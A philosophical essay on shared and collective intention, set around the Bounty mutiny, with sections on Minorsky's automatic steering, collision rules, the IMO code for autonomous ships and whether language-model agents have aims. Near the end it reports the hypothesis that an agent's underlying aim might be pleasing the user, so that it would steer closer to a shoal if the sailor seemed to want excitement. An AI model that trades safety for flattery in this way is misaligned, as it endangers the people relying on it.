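To ask whether Heywood joined the mutineers, we need to know what there was for him to join. The Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman analyses a shared intention as a set of connected individual intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) gives his conditions for two people, with "J" standing for what they do together. Each must intend that they J. Each must also intend that they J because of both their intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh. All of this must be common knowledge between them. Subplans mesh if they can all be carried out together, so the people need not have the same reasons or agree on every detail in advance.

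Christian and the armed seamen satisfy these conditions fairly well. Each intended that they take the ship and relied on the others' intending it too, and by half past five they all knew this. Christian wanted to be rid of Bligh, while others may have wanted to go back to Tahiti. They settled some details as they went. Christian first offered Bligh's party a small, rotten boat, and gave them the launch only after several men objected.

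Bratman's conditions fit the crew much less well on the day before the mutiny. A seaman who hauled on ropes for his wages, and to avoid a flogging, need not have cared whether any breadfruit reached the West Indies. He intended to do his work, but it is doubtful that he intended the crew to deliver the plants. This does not refute Bratman, who confines his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, but it does mean that his account leaves out the ordinary condition of a ship's crew.

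Critics have also questioned whether anyone can intend that a group do something. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, argues that people can intend only their own actions. On this view, I cannot intend that you buy me dinner, though I can intend to do something that might lead you to buy it. If Art and Mary each intend to go to a film, Art intends to go himself and Mary intends to go herself, so even these intentions differ in content. Stoutland considers "I intend that we J" a technical phrase that assumes what is in dispute.

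Bratman replies that I can intend that we J if I can reliably predict that you will come to intend it too, because our two intentions will then together settle whether we do. Christian's recruiting illustrates this. One of the mutineers recalled decades later that Christian first approached the seaman Matthew Quintal, who thought the attempt too dangerous, and then Isaac Martin, who was all for it. While Quintal hesitated, Christian could only hope that they would take the ship, but he could intend it once he knew that enough men would follow him. Bratman's reply seems a good answer to Stoutland, since people often make plans that depend on what they expect others to decide.

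Another worry is that the analysis is circular. If each man intends that they take the ship *together*, he seems already to have the idea of a shared intention that Bratman set out to explain. Bratman can answer by describing the joint activity neutrally, as several men overpowering the captain and controlling the ship, and saying that their responsiveness to one another makes it cooperative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this removes the difficulty, because responding to one another in the right way may itself require a sense of acting together. It is at least clear what the mutineers were responding to, since a man guarding the hatch could see whether the others still had hold of Bligh.

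### "We intend" in a single head

In 1988 the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed an analysis that required less of each participant. On their analysis, a person "we-intends" a joint action if she intends to do her part, believes that the others will do theirs, and believes that everyone involved believes the action is possible. The seaman who works for his wages may well meet these conditions. Tuomela later distinguished acting as a private person (the I-mode) from acting as a member of a group (the we-mode). The seaman could haul a rope in either mode, and in a calm sea an observer would see no difference.

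John Searle thought these conditions were too weak. He imagined business school graduates who have all learned that they will help humanity most if each pursues his own interests. Each intends to do his part by getting rich, expects the rest to do likewise, and knows that they all think this way. They appear to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they are not acting together, although they would be if they had made a pact on graduation day. Tuomela answered that he had never meant to reduce we-intentions to ordinary ones. Someone who intends to do her part *of a joint action* already thinks of the action as joint, and the graduates without a pact do not.

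Searle concluded that "we intend" is a basic kind of thought, which no combination of "I intend" and beliefs about other people can replace. Each participant thinks "we are doing this" and derives his own contribution from that thought, assuming that the others will contribute too. But Searle held that all intentions exist in individual heads, so that even a brain in a vat that had never met anyone could have a we-intention.

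On this account, whether Heywood joined the mutiny depends on whether he had the thought "we are taking the ship". His hand on the cutlass and his laugh are only evidence of what he was thinking. The account also describes Bligh just before his capture. He had gone to bed with an intention that might be put as "we are sailing to the West Indies", and he still had it while Christian's men were collecting muskets.

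The obvious objection is that by then much of the crew no longer shared the intention Bligh expressed with "we". If one person can have a collective intention that nobody else shares, Searle has not explained what sharing one requires. Two brains in neighbouring vats might each think "we are taking the ship" without doing anything together. Searle accepted that people can be wrong in this way, and said that such a person is mistaken about what he himself is doing as well as about the world. That fairly describes Bligh at five in the morning, but to explain what would have made him right, we have to look at how the men stood towards one another.

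### What the men in the launch owed one another

Margaret Gilbert, a British-born philosopher, begins with relations of this kind. On her account, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intending something "as a body". They create the commitment by openly showing one another that they are ready for it. Each then owes it to the others to act accordingly and may rebuke anyone who does not. No one can cancel the commitment alone. Gilbert calls people jointly committed in this way a plural subject, and does not require each of them to have the intention or belief personally.

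The best example from the *Bounty* is the launch. Islanders on Tofua killed one of the 19 men, and Bligh then proposed to sail to Timor, more than 3,000 nautical miles away. He asked the others to promise to live on an ounce of bread and a quarter pint of water a day, and everyone agreed. If a man had taken a second ounce, any of the others could have told him that the bread was not his to take. It would not have excused him to say that he had changed his mind, or that he had always thought the ration too small.

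Gilbert can also explain how Christian wronged his shipmates when he seized the *Bounty*. If the crew had jointly committed themselves to the voyage, he could not release himself from that commitment. Heywood's behaviour also matters differently on her account than on Searle's. If he and the armed men had openly treated his hand on the cutlass as a sign that he was with them, the gesture would have helped to bind him, whatever he privately felt. But he let go of the cutlass when Purcell spoke to him.

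Bratman accepts that people who act together usually come to owe one another something, but he thinks these obligations result from acting together and are not part of what acting together is. Two people could sing a duet, for example, even if each had announced that she was free to stop whenever she liked. The mutiny gives one reason to side with him, since it sounds odd to say that the mutineers had a duty to one another to commit a capital crime. Gilbert replies that these obligations are not moral ones but belong to the relationship between the parties. On her view, a mutineer who slipped away to warn Bligh would have let his fellows down even if he did the right thing.

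The reply works for the armed men but is harder to accept for Coleman, whom the mutineers had kept for his skills. Gilbert has argued that even an agreement made under coercion creates obligations of this non-moral kind. On this view, if Coleman had agreed under threat to help sail the ship to Tubuai, he would have owed Christian his work. Many people will prefer to say that he owed Christian nothing and was waiting for his chance.

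Her rule that nobody can withdraw alone is also more plausible for 18 men in a boat than for a navy or a nation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this doubt by asking whether a single member of a political community could hold all the others to a social contract.

### Roles that outlast the men who hold them

The discussion so far has mostly left out the Navy, which owned the ship, appointed Bligh and hanged three of the crew. The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig tries to account for institutions without adding any agents beyond individual people. He starts with sentences such as "we launched the boat". In his view, this means that there was one event, the launching, that each of us helped to bring about, and it does not require a further agent called "we". He holds that people share an intention when each of them intends that they bring something about according to a plan they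 share.

In *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017), Ludwig uses roles to extend this to organisations. A role such as commander or armourer is a position in a shared plan, defined by constitutive rules that have force because the people concerned accept them. An institution acts when people in the relevant roles do what their roles require. Because the roles stay the same when their holders change, we can say that the Navy fought the Spanish in 1588 and the French in 1805, though nobody took part in both.

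Ludwig's account handles the split better than theories built for small groups of equals. Bligh remained commander in the launch because his commission depended on the Admiralty's acceptance, not Christian's. On the *Bounty*, Christian gave orders and the others mostly obeyed, so they had accepted him as a kind of captain, but he held no such role in the Navy. There were now two sets of roles, and "the crew of the *Bounty*" referred to different men depending on which set one meant.

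It is harder to see how an institution's action can belong to members who had nothing to do with it. The Admiralty sent the *Pandora* to Tahiti, and if the Navy did this, then so did thousands of sailors, most of whom had never heard of Tahiti. Ludwig treats such cases as action by proxy. One person's act can count as the group's because the members contribute by accepting an arrangement that gives him authority to act for them. This is convincing for a club that elects a spokesman. But the Navy forced many of its sailors into service, and some obeyed only because they feared the lash. Ludwig can say that they accepted their officers' authority in the sense that they went along with it, but that is a very slight contribution to the *Pandora*'s voyage.

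### Three officers and two premises

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit ask whether a group can itself meet the conditions that any agent must meet, rather than trying to analyse group action into what members intend. An agent represents how things are, has aims, and acts on its representations to achieve those aims. Pettit had earlier added three requirements of rationality. An agent must have consistent attitudes, form the beliefs and intentions that its other attitudes require, and take a view on whatever bears on what it intends.

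List and Pettit show that a group cannot meet these requirements simply by voting on every question. Suppose three officers try a sailor who stayed aboard during a mutiny. They agree that he is guilty if and only if he was free to leave in the boat and knew that staying meant joining the mutineers. They then vote as follows.

| | Was he free to leave? | Did he know what staying meant? | Is he guilty? |
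|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second officer | Yes | No | No |
| Third officer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, although each officer's own answers are consistent. Two out of three officers say that the sailor was free to leave, and two out of three say that he knew what staying meant. Together these answers make him guilty, yet two out of three say that he is not. With the officers' opinions unchanged, the court would hang the sailor if it voted on the premises and drew the conclusion from them, but free him if it voted only on the verdict.

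Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it has to accept any consistent set of votes, give every voter the same weight and treat every proposition in the same way. A group that wants to be rational therefore has to give up one of these conditions. Pettit recommended giving priority to the premises, an approach he called collectivising reason. The court would then hold that the sailor is guilty even though most of its judges think he is not.

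List and Pettit accept that the members' attitudes and the procedure together fix what a group judges, but not one proposition at a time. This is their answer to the possible objection that the court's judgment is only the officers' votes plus a rule the officers adopted, which is similar to Rupert's doubt about navigation teams. Somebody who knows only what each officer thinks about the sailor's guilt cannot tell what the court will decide. Two of the three officers already agree with the sailor's lawyer on the verdict, but he will still lose unless he changes a vote on one of the premises. To see this, he has to treat the court as having its own line of reasoning.

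Before the mutiny, the *Bounty*'s crew was an agent by most of these tests. It had an estimate of its position, an aim, and the means of correcting its course. But it avoided the voting problem because Bligh made the decisions, and the members' judgments did not carry equal weight. Within the limits of the Navy's orders, his judgments were the ship's, so the crew as a group held few judgments that were not his.

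After the split, when the settlement on Tubuai failed, the men on the *Bounty* voted on whether to stay together. Sixteen chose to go ashore at Tahiti, the rest chose to stay with Christian, and each side did as it had voted. If the men had been a single agent, the majority's choice would have determined what all of them did.

### Stoutland's complaint about pianos

Stoutland thinks that most theories of shared action go wrong in their choice of examples. Philosophers write about people who paint a house or move a piano together. Most of us could not move a piano alone, but a very strong person conceivably could, so it is easy to think of the group's action as the coordinated actions of several individuals. Stoutland prefers examples such as passing a law or playing a symphony, which no one could do alone, however strong.

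He distinguishes two kinds of social agent. A plural agent, which we call "they", forms when people get together and do something, and it usually lasts only as long as the activity. A collective agent, such as a senate or a company, is an "it". It depends on a history of practice, outlives its members and typically has offices whose holders have the right to decide for it. Four friends who play a quartet one evening are a plural agent, but if they establish the Toledo Quartet, they create a collective agent that may continue after all four have left.

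Stoutland holds that social agents of both kinds have intentions of their own. A company may adopt, as a compromise, a sales target that none of its managers favours. He also thinks a group can know what it is doing in the way Anscombe said an individual can. If a company decides to close a plant and the staff fail to close it, the mistake is in the performance, not the decision, as with Anscombe's shopper.

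The voyage to Tahiti supports his complaint. The botanists watered plants, the sailors trimmed the sails and Bligh worked out the longitude. Considered one man at a time, these actions were unrelated, but they formed a single activity because the Navy was shipping breadfruit. Stoutland says that a company's action explains what its employees do, and not the other way round. The same seems true here, since even a seaman who knew nothing about breadfruit had to step round the pots because of the Navy's plan. Bratman's conditions exclude that seaman because they require each participant to intend the joint activity.

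The mutiny supports Stoutland less than it first appears to. Mutiny depends on an institution just as much as passing a law does, since pirates who put Bligh into a boat in the same way would have committed a different crime. But the men who mutinied were a plural agent by Stoutland's definition, because they came together that morning without offices, rules or a history. In his examples, the institution that makes the action possible also performs it. On the *Bounty*, the Navy made mutiny possible, but it was carried out by a few armed men, whom Bratman's theory describes rather well.

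Stoutland could reply that Bratman explains only how the mutineers seized a ship, and that the seizure still depended on the Navy to count as a mutiny. That is correct, but it concerns how the action may be described, and a description can depend on an institution even if no institution or other collective agent performs the action. Stoutland's claim that plural agents have intentions of their own also does little to settle the question before the court. Even if the mutineers intended as a group to take the *Bounty*, the court still had to find out whether Heywood, a midshipman, was one of them. It could not learn that from the group's intention, so it heard evidence about his cutlass, his laugh and what he had said to the boatswain.

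The removal test gives different results for what the armed men did and what Heywood did. If there had never been a navy, the armed men could still have overpowered the man in charge of a ship and sent him off in a boat, and they could have intended to do it together. Heywood could still have stood by, frightened and undecided, as he says he did. But he would have had no duty to stop them, so he could not have been guilty of failing in that duty.

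## Automatic steering and ships without crews

The court at Portsmouth could condemn Heywood for doing nothing because he had duties as a member of a crew. Many ships now hold a course with nobody at the wheel, and a few can avoid other ships without help from anyone on board. The machines that do this belong to no crew, so we can use them to find out in practice how much of a sailor's work depends on belonging to one.

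### Easing and meeting

A large ship keeps swinging for some time after her rudder returns to the centre. If the helmsman waits until the compass shows the right heading before centring the rudder, the ship will swing past it. A good helmsman eases the rudder while the ship is still turning, then "meets her" by turning the rudder the other way to stop the swing.

Nicolas Minorsky, an engineer in the Russian navy who emigrated to the United States in 1918, built a theory of steering around these two movements. In *Automatic steering device*, a patent he applied for that November, he wrote that a good helmsman's value depends greatly on easing and meeting the ship at the right moment. Sceptics doubted that any device could replace the intuition this seemed to require. Minorsky compared their objection to the early belief that a steam engine would always need a boy to let in the steam at the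 right time.

He took the argument further in a 1922 paper. Petitgirard (2015), in *L'ingénieur Nicolas Minorsky (1885–1970) et les mathématiques pour l'ingénierie navale*, quotes his claim that accurate steering is a matter of "suitable timing based on actual observation". A helmsman who cannot observe how the ship is moving will steer badly, however good his intuition. Minorsky concluded that it should be possible to work out mathematically how the timing depends on the observations.

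Minorsky's patent lists three things to observe: how far the ship is off course, how fast she is turning, and how quickly that rate of turn is changing. The helmsman reads the first from his compass. He can estimate the second by watching how fast the bearing of some object changes, if there is no mist or smoke. In Minorsky's view, the helmsman cannot observe the third at all, although sailors talk vaguely about a ship's "tendency to yaw". So although Minorsky took easing and meeting from good helmsmen, he thought instruments could time both movements better than any helmsman.

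A device that responded only to the compass would always move the rudder too late, and the ship would zigzag across its course. Minorsky added a gyrometer, which measures how fast the ship is turning. The compass controlled one electric motor and the gyrometer another, and gears combined the movements of the two motors into a single movement of the rudder.

### The steering law

Minorsky's analysis led to a law that engineers now use to control all sorts of machinery. Let *e* be the heading error, the number of degrees by which the ship points away from her course, and let *r* be the angle of the rudder, counted as positive when it turns her back. The law is

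*r* = *ae* + *b*∫*e* d*t* + *c* (d*e*/d*t*)

The rudder angle is a weighted sum of the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The designer chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c* to suit the ship.

Suppose the weights are 1 on the error, 0 on the total and 8 seconds on the rate. A gust has pushed the ship off course, and she is now turning back at a steady half a degree per second. When she is 5 degrees off, the law gives 5 − 8 × 0.5, or 1 degree of rudder. At 4 degrees it gives none, so the device has eased the rudder. At 2 degrees it gives 2 − 4 = −2, and the device meets the swing by putting the rudder 2 degrees the other way before she reaches her course.

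These weights work less well in a steady wind. If the wind pushes the bow round so hard that the ship needs 3 degrees of rudder to go straight, the device will supply them only while the error is 3 degrees, so the ship will settle 3 degrees off course. A small weight on the total, such as 0.02 per second, corrects this. The error keeps adding to the total until, at 150 degree-seconds, the total alone produces 3 degrees of rudder and the ship can point on course. Sailors call this steady rudder angle weather helm, and an early steering patent, *Automatic control of the steering of dirigible craft*, makes it proportional to the accumulated error. The helmsman of the *John S. McCain* was doing something similar by hand when he held a few degrees of right rudder against the current.

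Minorsky arrived at the total indirectly, by considering devices in which the error sets how fast the rudder moves instead of its angle. The rudder then keeps moving for as long as there is an error, so its angle depends on the total error so far. He proved that with such a device, a constant disturbance has no lasting effect on the ship's heading.

Too much weight on the total, however, makes the ship swing ever more widely, because the total still contains old errors when she is back on course. Minorsky worked out the limit. Let *A* be the ship's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to change her rate of turn. Let *B* be the water's resistance to her turning, and *k* the turning force that each degree of rudder provides. With positive weights on the error and the total, the ship will settle on her course only if

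*a*(*B* + *kc*) > *Ab*

More weight on the rate therefore allows more weight on the total. The analysis also showed that as ships get larger, *A* grows faster than *B*, so swings die out more slowly unless the device responds to the rate. According to Petitgirard, this is why methods that worked on small boats had failed on big ships.

In 1923 Minorsky tested a device on the battleship USS *New Mexico*. At first it used the error and the rate but not the accumulated total, as in the example above, and he later added a response to the acceleration. It held the course well, but the US Navy dropped the project in 1930. Petitgirard considers the reason psychological, since a naval captain reported that the men at sea were "very definitely and strenuously opposed to automatic steering". Bennett (1984) ranks the 1922 paper with the founding works of control theory, although many engineers who studied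 similar controllers for factories had never heard of it.

### What the device shares with the helmsman

If an officer sets the device to 250 degrees, it does much of what a helmsman would do on hearing the same figure. If the ship is heading 242, either one moves the rudder to reduce the 8-degree error. Anyone who defines purpose by feedback, as Rosenblueth and colleagues did, should say that the device is as purposeful as the helmsman.

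The helmsman also knows why he is steering 250. He can say that the conning officer ordered it, and if he sees a pier ahead he can ask whether she meant 350. The device would steer the ship into the pier, but this would not be disobedience, because an officer had only adjusted the device and it had never obeyed anyone.

*The Automatic Pilot*, a 1924 newspaper report, described the new steering gear on the liner *Berengaria* in grander terms. According to the report, once someone had set the course, the master gyrocompass could be considered "in charge of the ship", while the man at the wheel was seldom more than a passive onlooker. This fairly described what moved the rudder, but being in charge of a ship, as the officer of the deck was on the *McCain*, means having authority over other people and having to answer for the result. The gyrocompass had no authority over the man at the wheel,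 who was there to take over from it in an emergency.

Minorsky's patent shows where the device needed people. Its electrical resistances let the crew change how strongly it responded to the compass and the gyrometer. In a rough sea they might make it less sensitive, so that the rudder did not move back and forth constantly. For target practice they would want the most accurate steering possible, because yawing spoils a battleship's gunfire. Nothing in the ship's heading indicated that the crew was about to practise gunnery, so somebody had to adjust the device. Minorsky also recommended a mechanism to stop the device's normal operation if the ship strayed beyond a set angle, because he took this as a sign that the ship was no longer responding to the rudder. A person then had to find out what was wrong.

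### Actions that a machine can copy

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), the sociologist Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, who defends the community view of rules, propose a general test for which human jobs a machine can take over. They divide intentional actions into two kinds. One kind is mimeomorphic actions, which people try to carry out in the same way whenever the situation is the same, or are at least content to do so. Dialling a telephone number is an example. Someone who did not know what a telephone was could copy the finger movements and get through.

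People have to vary how they carry out polimorphic actions to suit the social context. The "poli" in the name alludes to the Greek *polis*, or city-state, as well as to "poly", meaning many. A woman who greets a colleague warmly on Monday morning, and then greets him in exactly the same way each time they pass in the corridor, will soon seem to be mocking him. To greet him properly, she has to know how people in her office treat one another. Collins and Kusch hold that machines can mimic only mimeomorphic actions, because machines have not grown up in a society and cannot know which variations are right.

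The movements of the wheel differ each time someone steers a heading, but they vary with the wind, the waves and the ship, not with what anybody on board thinks of anybody else. Under Minorsky's law, steering in the same way means always giving the same rudder angle for the same error, total and rate. Steering a heading is therefore mimeomorphic, and Collins and Kusch's test correctly predicts that a machine can do it. Choosing how closely to steer is different, because it depends on whether the crew is practising gunnery or trying to spare the steering gear.

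Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) contrasts balancing on a bicycle with riding one through traffic. Balancing is a problem in mechanics, but a cyclist in traffic has to know what drivers in that city expect of cyclists. Keeping a ship on a heading differs from steering it through traffic in a similar way, though at sea the expectations are partly written down.

### Giving way in traffic

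The current International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) date from 1972. Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots when its officer of the watch sees another ship 5.7 miles to the north-east, heading west at the same speed. If neither ship changes course or speed, they will collide in 20 minutes. The officer can tell because the other ship stays on a bearing of 045 degrees as it approaches, and under the rules a bearing that does not appreciably change is a sign of danger. The other ship is on his right, so he must keep out of its way and, if he can, avoid crossing ahead of it. The other ship's officer must at first keep to the same course and speed.

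If the first ship turns 50 degrees to the right at once, she will pass behind the other and come no closer than about 2.4 miles. If she turns 5 degrees to the right every two minutes, until she has turned 40 degrees in all, the closest distance will be about 1.2 miles. Both figures ignore the time she takes to turn. A program designed to stay at least a mile from other ships and stray as little as possible from its route might well make the small turns.

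The officer on the other ship cannot see the program's calculations. After six minutes of small turns, the bearing between the ships will have changed by less than 3 degrees, and he may reasonably conclude that nobody is giving way. The rules then allow him to manoeuvre, which would invalidate the program's calculation, because that relied on him keeping his course and speed. If the first ship had turned 50 degrees at night, he would have seen the green light on her right side disappear and the red light on her left appear. The COLREGs therefore call for alterations large enough to be "readily apparent to another vessel" and advise against a succession of small ones.

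A navigator who gives way properly uses one turn both to avoid the other ship and to show its officer that he is avoiding it. He could avoid a drifting log without needing to show anyone that he was doing so. Giving way also requires a rule that settles which ship should turn. Without one, he could get out of the other ship's way, but this would not count as giving way.

A programmer could encode the rules discussed so far without much trouble, for instance by forbidding turns of less than 30 degrees. Rule 2 is harder to program. Under it, complying with the other rules does not excuse anyone who neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. For example, no rule states that a moving ship must keep clear of one at anchor, but any competent navigator knows this. Navigators learn such things from one another, much as shoppers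 learn when it is rude to leave without saying goodbye. Rule 2 also allows for cases where a navigator may have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

A programmer can add the anchored ship to the program as soon as a sailor mentions it, but nobody has a complete list of such cases, and the practice can change. If a fishing fleet and a ferry company develop an understanding about who waits for whom at a harbour mouth, a stranger who follows only the written rules will surprise both. Giving way in such waters is polimorphic by Collins and Kusch's definition, because two situations with the same geometry can require different manoeuvres.

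### Whether a machine can give way

Later developments have weakened Collins and Kusch's claim that a machine could not mimic this. Driverless taxis have carried members of the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, since 2020, on roads shared with human drivers who have local habits. A program can learn a good deal about a society's ways of varying an action from records of what people have done, as language models have from people's writing, though Collins and Kusch assumed that only someone who lives in the society could pick these up. The tracks of ships passing a harbour mouth would contain evidence of the understanding between the ferries and the fishing fleet, even if nobody had written it down.

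They would have a good reply, however. DevelopSense, a software-testing consultancy that has adopted several of Collins's ideas, describes what he calls repair, in which people fix up their dealings with one another, and especially with machines. A human navigator who recognises a crewless ship may give it twice the usual room. If the ship then makes a clumsy turn, no harm is done, and its record of safe encounters will be partly due to the navigator's caution. To judge whether a machine gives way well, one has to look at what the other ships did as well as how close they came.

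Ships in sight of one another exchange sound signals, such as one short blast for a turn to the right, and their officers also call each other by radio. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate either. With the right equipment, a machine could count whistle blasts without an upbringing in a society. A radio call is more like the secretary's question about the next ten minutes, because its meaning can depend on what both parties know about the situation.

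The COLREGs also require an officer who cannot understand "the intentions or actions" of an approaching vessel to sound at least five short blasts. On a ship with a crew, the vessel's intentions are those of the people on her bridge. The master of the *Alnic MC* was reasoning about such people when he misread the *McCain*'s turn. But when a crewless ship turns, there may be no one who intended that particular turn, even if she is working perfectly. An officer nearby can still often predict what she will do next by assuming that her designers wanted her to follow the COLREGs. His reading will be correct if the ship does what he expects, whether or not anyone on shore knows he is there.

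### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has spent nearly a decade deciding how to regulate such ships. In May 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee adopted IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which took effect on 1 July. The code covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, including those that carry a crew, but not warships. It is voluntary for now. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) schedules a trial period, work on a mandatory version in 2028, its adoption by July 2030 and its entry into force on 1 January 2032.

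The cyberneticists of 1943 would have approved of the code's definitions of "agent" and "control". An agent is a human or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions, which include making decisions. Control is "purposeful action on or in a process, to meet specified objectives". By these definitions, a program that steers a ship around a tanker is an agent that acts purposefully.

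The same program is not responsible for the ship, though. Under the code, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, however it is operated. The master may work from a control centre on land, but should be on board if anybody else is. Several people may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time. The code therefore uses "responsible" in two senses. Software can be responsible for steering in that steering is its function, as pumping is the heart's. The master is responsible for the ship as the holder of an office, with duties that he or she can fail to perform.

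Suppose the program turns a ship 50 degrees to avoid a tanker while its master is on shore reading a weather report. He does not know that the ship has turned, so by Anscombe's test he did not turn it intentionally, although he did intend it to avoid other ships without consulting him. His job makes him responsible for the turn whether or not anyone intended it, just as a captain is responsible for what the watch does while he sleeps.

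Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns that this responsibility is for running the ship, and that the code does not settle who is legally liable after an accident. The code also provides for the accountability of companies that develop, deploy or operate the software. Leite Neves da Luz worries less about a gap in responsibility, with nobody to blame, than about a "capability gap", in which the master has the responsibility but lacks the information, time or means to act on it.

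Several of the code's provisions would reduce this risk, and they correspond closely to what went wrong on the *McCain*. A new master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The navigation system's override should be simple, work independently of that system and take effect immediately, whereas many of the *McCain*'s crew misunderstood what their red button did. The system should not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval, and should alert him if conditions require a change to it. If the ship can no longer operate within the limits set for her, she should enter a "fallback state" that her designers have planned and tested. Minorsky's device of 1918 had a much simpler fallback, since it only stopped.

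The role of ship's master can involve demanding duties, such as rescue at sea. The law of the sea requires states to make the masters of their ships help people in danger, if they can do so without serious danger to the ship. A master in an office can order a crewless ship towards a sinking yacht, but the order is of little use if the people in the water cannot get aboard. The code therefore calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew.

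The coming trial period could also provide evidence on how well these ships give way. Leite Neves da Luz argues that the trial should cover near misses and failed attempts by people to take control, as well as the number of voyages without casualties. The code already calls for ships to keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the system's decisions. Those records will show when an autonomous ship turned and what her program had calculated, but investigators will have to ask the other officers whether they understood her.

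## Language-model agents given a goal

Unlike the steering program of a crewless ship, a language model can answer Anscombe's question "Why?" in fluent English. A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers make one into an agent by running it repeatedly and letting it use tools, such as a web browser or programs it writes. Suppose a sailor asks an agent to plan a passage between two harbours. The agent looks up the tides, reads the chart data, draws a route and writes in its notes, "I will keep clear of the shoal."

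If the sailor had written that sentence, it would express an intention, but philosophers disagree about what it expresses when an agent writes it. Interpretationists attribute the aim to the agent if doing so predicts its behaviour well. Practice theorists ask whether the agent can commit itself to anything, and whether anyone can hold it to what it wrote. Others think the agent has no aims and only serves the sailor's. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so better models alone are unlikely to end them.

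### Predicting the route

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called the interpretationists' method the intentional stance. We assume that a thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Predicting a language model's behaviour from physics or from its design is hard, because nobody can follow the billions of multiplications inside it and its developers wrote no instructions about shoals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's claim that anything the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

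If the agent aims to keep clear of the shoal, we can predict more than what it will write. When a new survey shows that the shoal reaches half a mile further north, the agent should move its route without being asked. When the forecast changes and the boat has to zigzag, each leg should end short of the shoal. *AI Wellbeing* makes a similar argument about an agent that organises a party. Without that goal, little would connect the agent's many conversations in a day or explain why the party gradually takes shape.

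In a 2026 paper, Goldstein and Levinstein find striking evidence for this view in coding agents, which divide up a large job, test what they write and change their plans when a test fails. But they consider the question open. One objection is that the user's prompt supplies the agent's goals, so its desires don't seem to be its own. This seems weak, since the hired hand on the moor got his heading from his employer and still kept to it intentionally.

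Another difficulty is that an agent may begin each session with no memory of the last. Many agents keep notes, however, and *AI Wellbeing* suggests that the best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in its notes stating that desire. The sentence about the shoal might then help to produce the agent's behaviour as well as describe it. One could test this by deleting the sentence and seeing whether the route changed.

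Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with a single aim. Perhaps each session involves a separate agent, so the agent playing chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poem written on Monday. Or perhaps the model always has the same underlying aim, such as pleasing the user. It would then avoid the shoal only to please the sailor, and might steer closer if he seemed to want excitement.

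In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers something like the separate agents. He thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He sets aside whether its beliefs are real by calling them quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whatever else is true of it.

Even a stable agent may fit more than one interpretation. Suppose the water over the shoal is 1.5 metres deep at the lowest tide and 4.5 metres deep at high water, and the boat needs 2 metres. An agent that aims to keep clear of the shoal will always go round it. An agent that aims only to avoid running aground will also go round at low water, but may cut across at high water. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that several attributions can predict the same behaviour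 in every situation we care about, and that there may be no fact about which is right. We can at least guess that animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate, but it is unclear what drives a language model has, if any.

Interpretationists can accept this. If the two aims would lead to different routes at high water, we can ask the agent for a high-water plan. If they would lead to the same behaviour in every situation, an interpretationist will say that there was only one aim, described in two ways.

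Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a stronger conclusion without relying on a theory of this kind. They argue from models' behaviour that sophisticated ones have full beliefs, desires and intentions. They reject the objection that a model is "just" a word predictor, which starts from low-level details of how it computes. One could as easily say that a sailor is just a collection of cells. They also reject objections based on planning mistakes, because people make those too. When critics name something a model lacks, such as a body, they reply either that the model has it or that thinking doesn't require it. Critics must then explain why the missing feature matters, but we still can't tell from this argument which of two aims an agent has.

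### Coherent advice from random answers

Harold Garfinkel, the sociologist whose work Button set against Hutchins's, reported an experiment in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) that is relevant to anyone who relies on interpretation. Ten undergraduates believed they were trying out a new form of counselling. Each described a personal problem and then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions, which a counsellor in another room answered over an intercom. After each answer the student recorded some comments. The counsellor was an experimenter, who had fixed the answers in advance using a table of random numbers.

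One student asked whether he should keep dating a girl his father seemed to disapprove of. The counsellor said no. The student then asked whether he should discuss it further with his father, and the counsellor said yes. He said yes again when asked whether the student should date the girl if his father agreed only reluctantly. The second yes surprised the student, who supposed that the counsellor didn't quite understand his father. Other students also found reasons behind the answers, and reinterpreted earlier answers to fit later ones.

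The students could make sense of each answer after hearing it, but they could not have predicted the next one better than chance. Garfinkel's result therefore does not refute interpretationism, which requires successful prediction, but it does mean that the sailor's impression that the agent has a plan is poor evidence that it has one. He is even easier to mislead than the students were, because the agent's notes are coherent before he interprets them.

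### Whether the agent has committed itself

The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), explained language as a practice in which speakers undertake commitments and listeners keep score of what each speaker is committed and entitled to. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment to defend it, and someone who says "I will" acknowledges a commitment to act. If an agent says it will avoid a shoal but the third leg of its route crosses it, the statement and the route are incompatible, and a navigator in that position would have to change one or the other.

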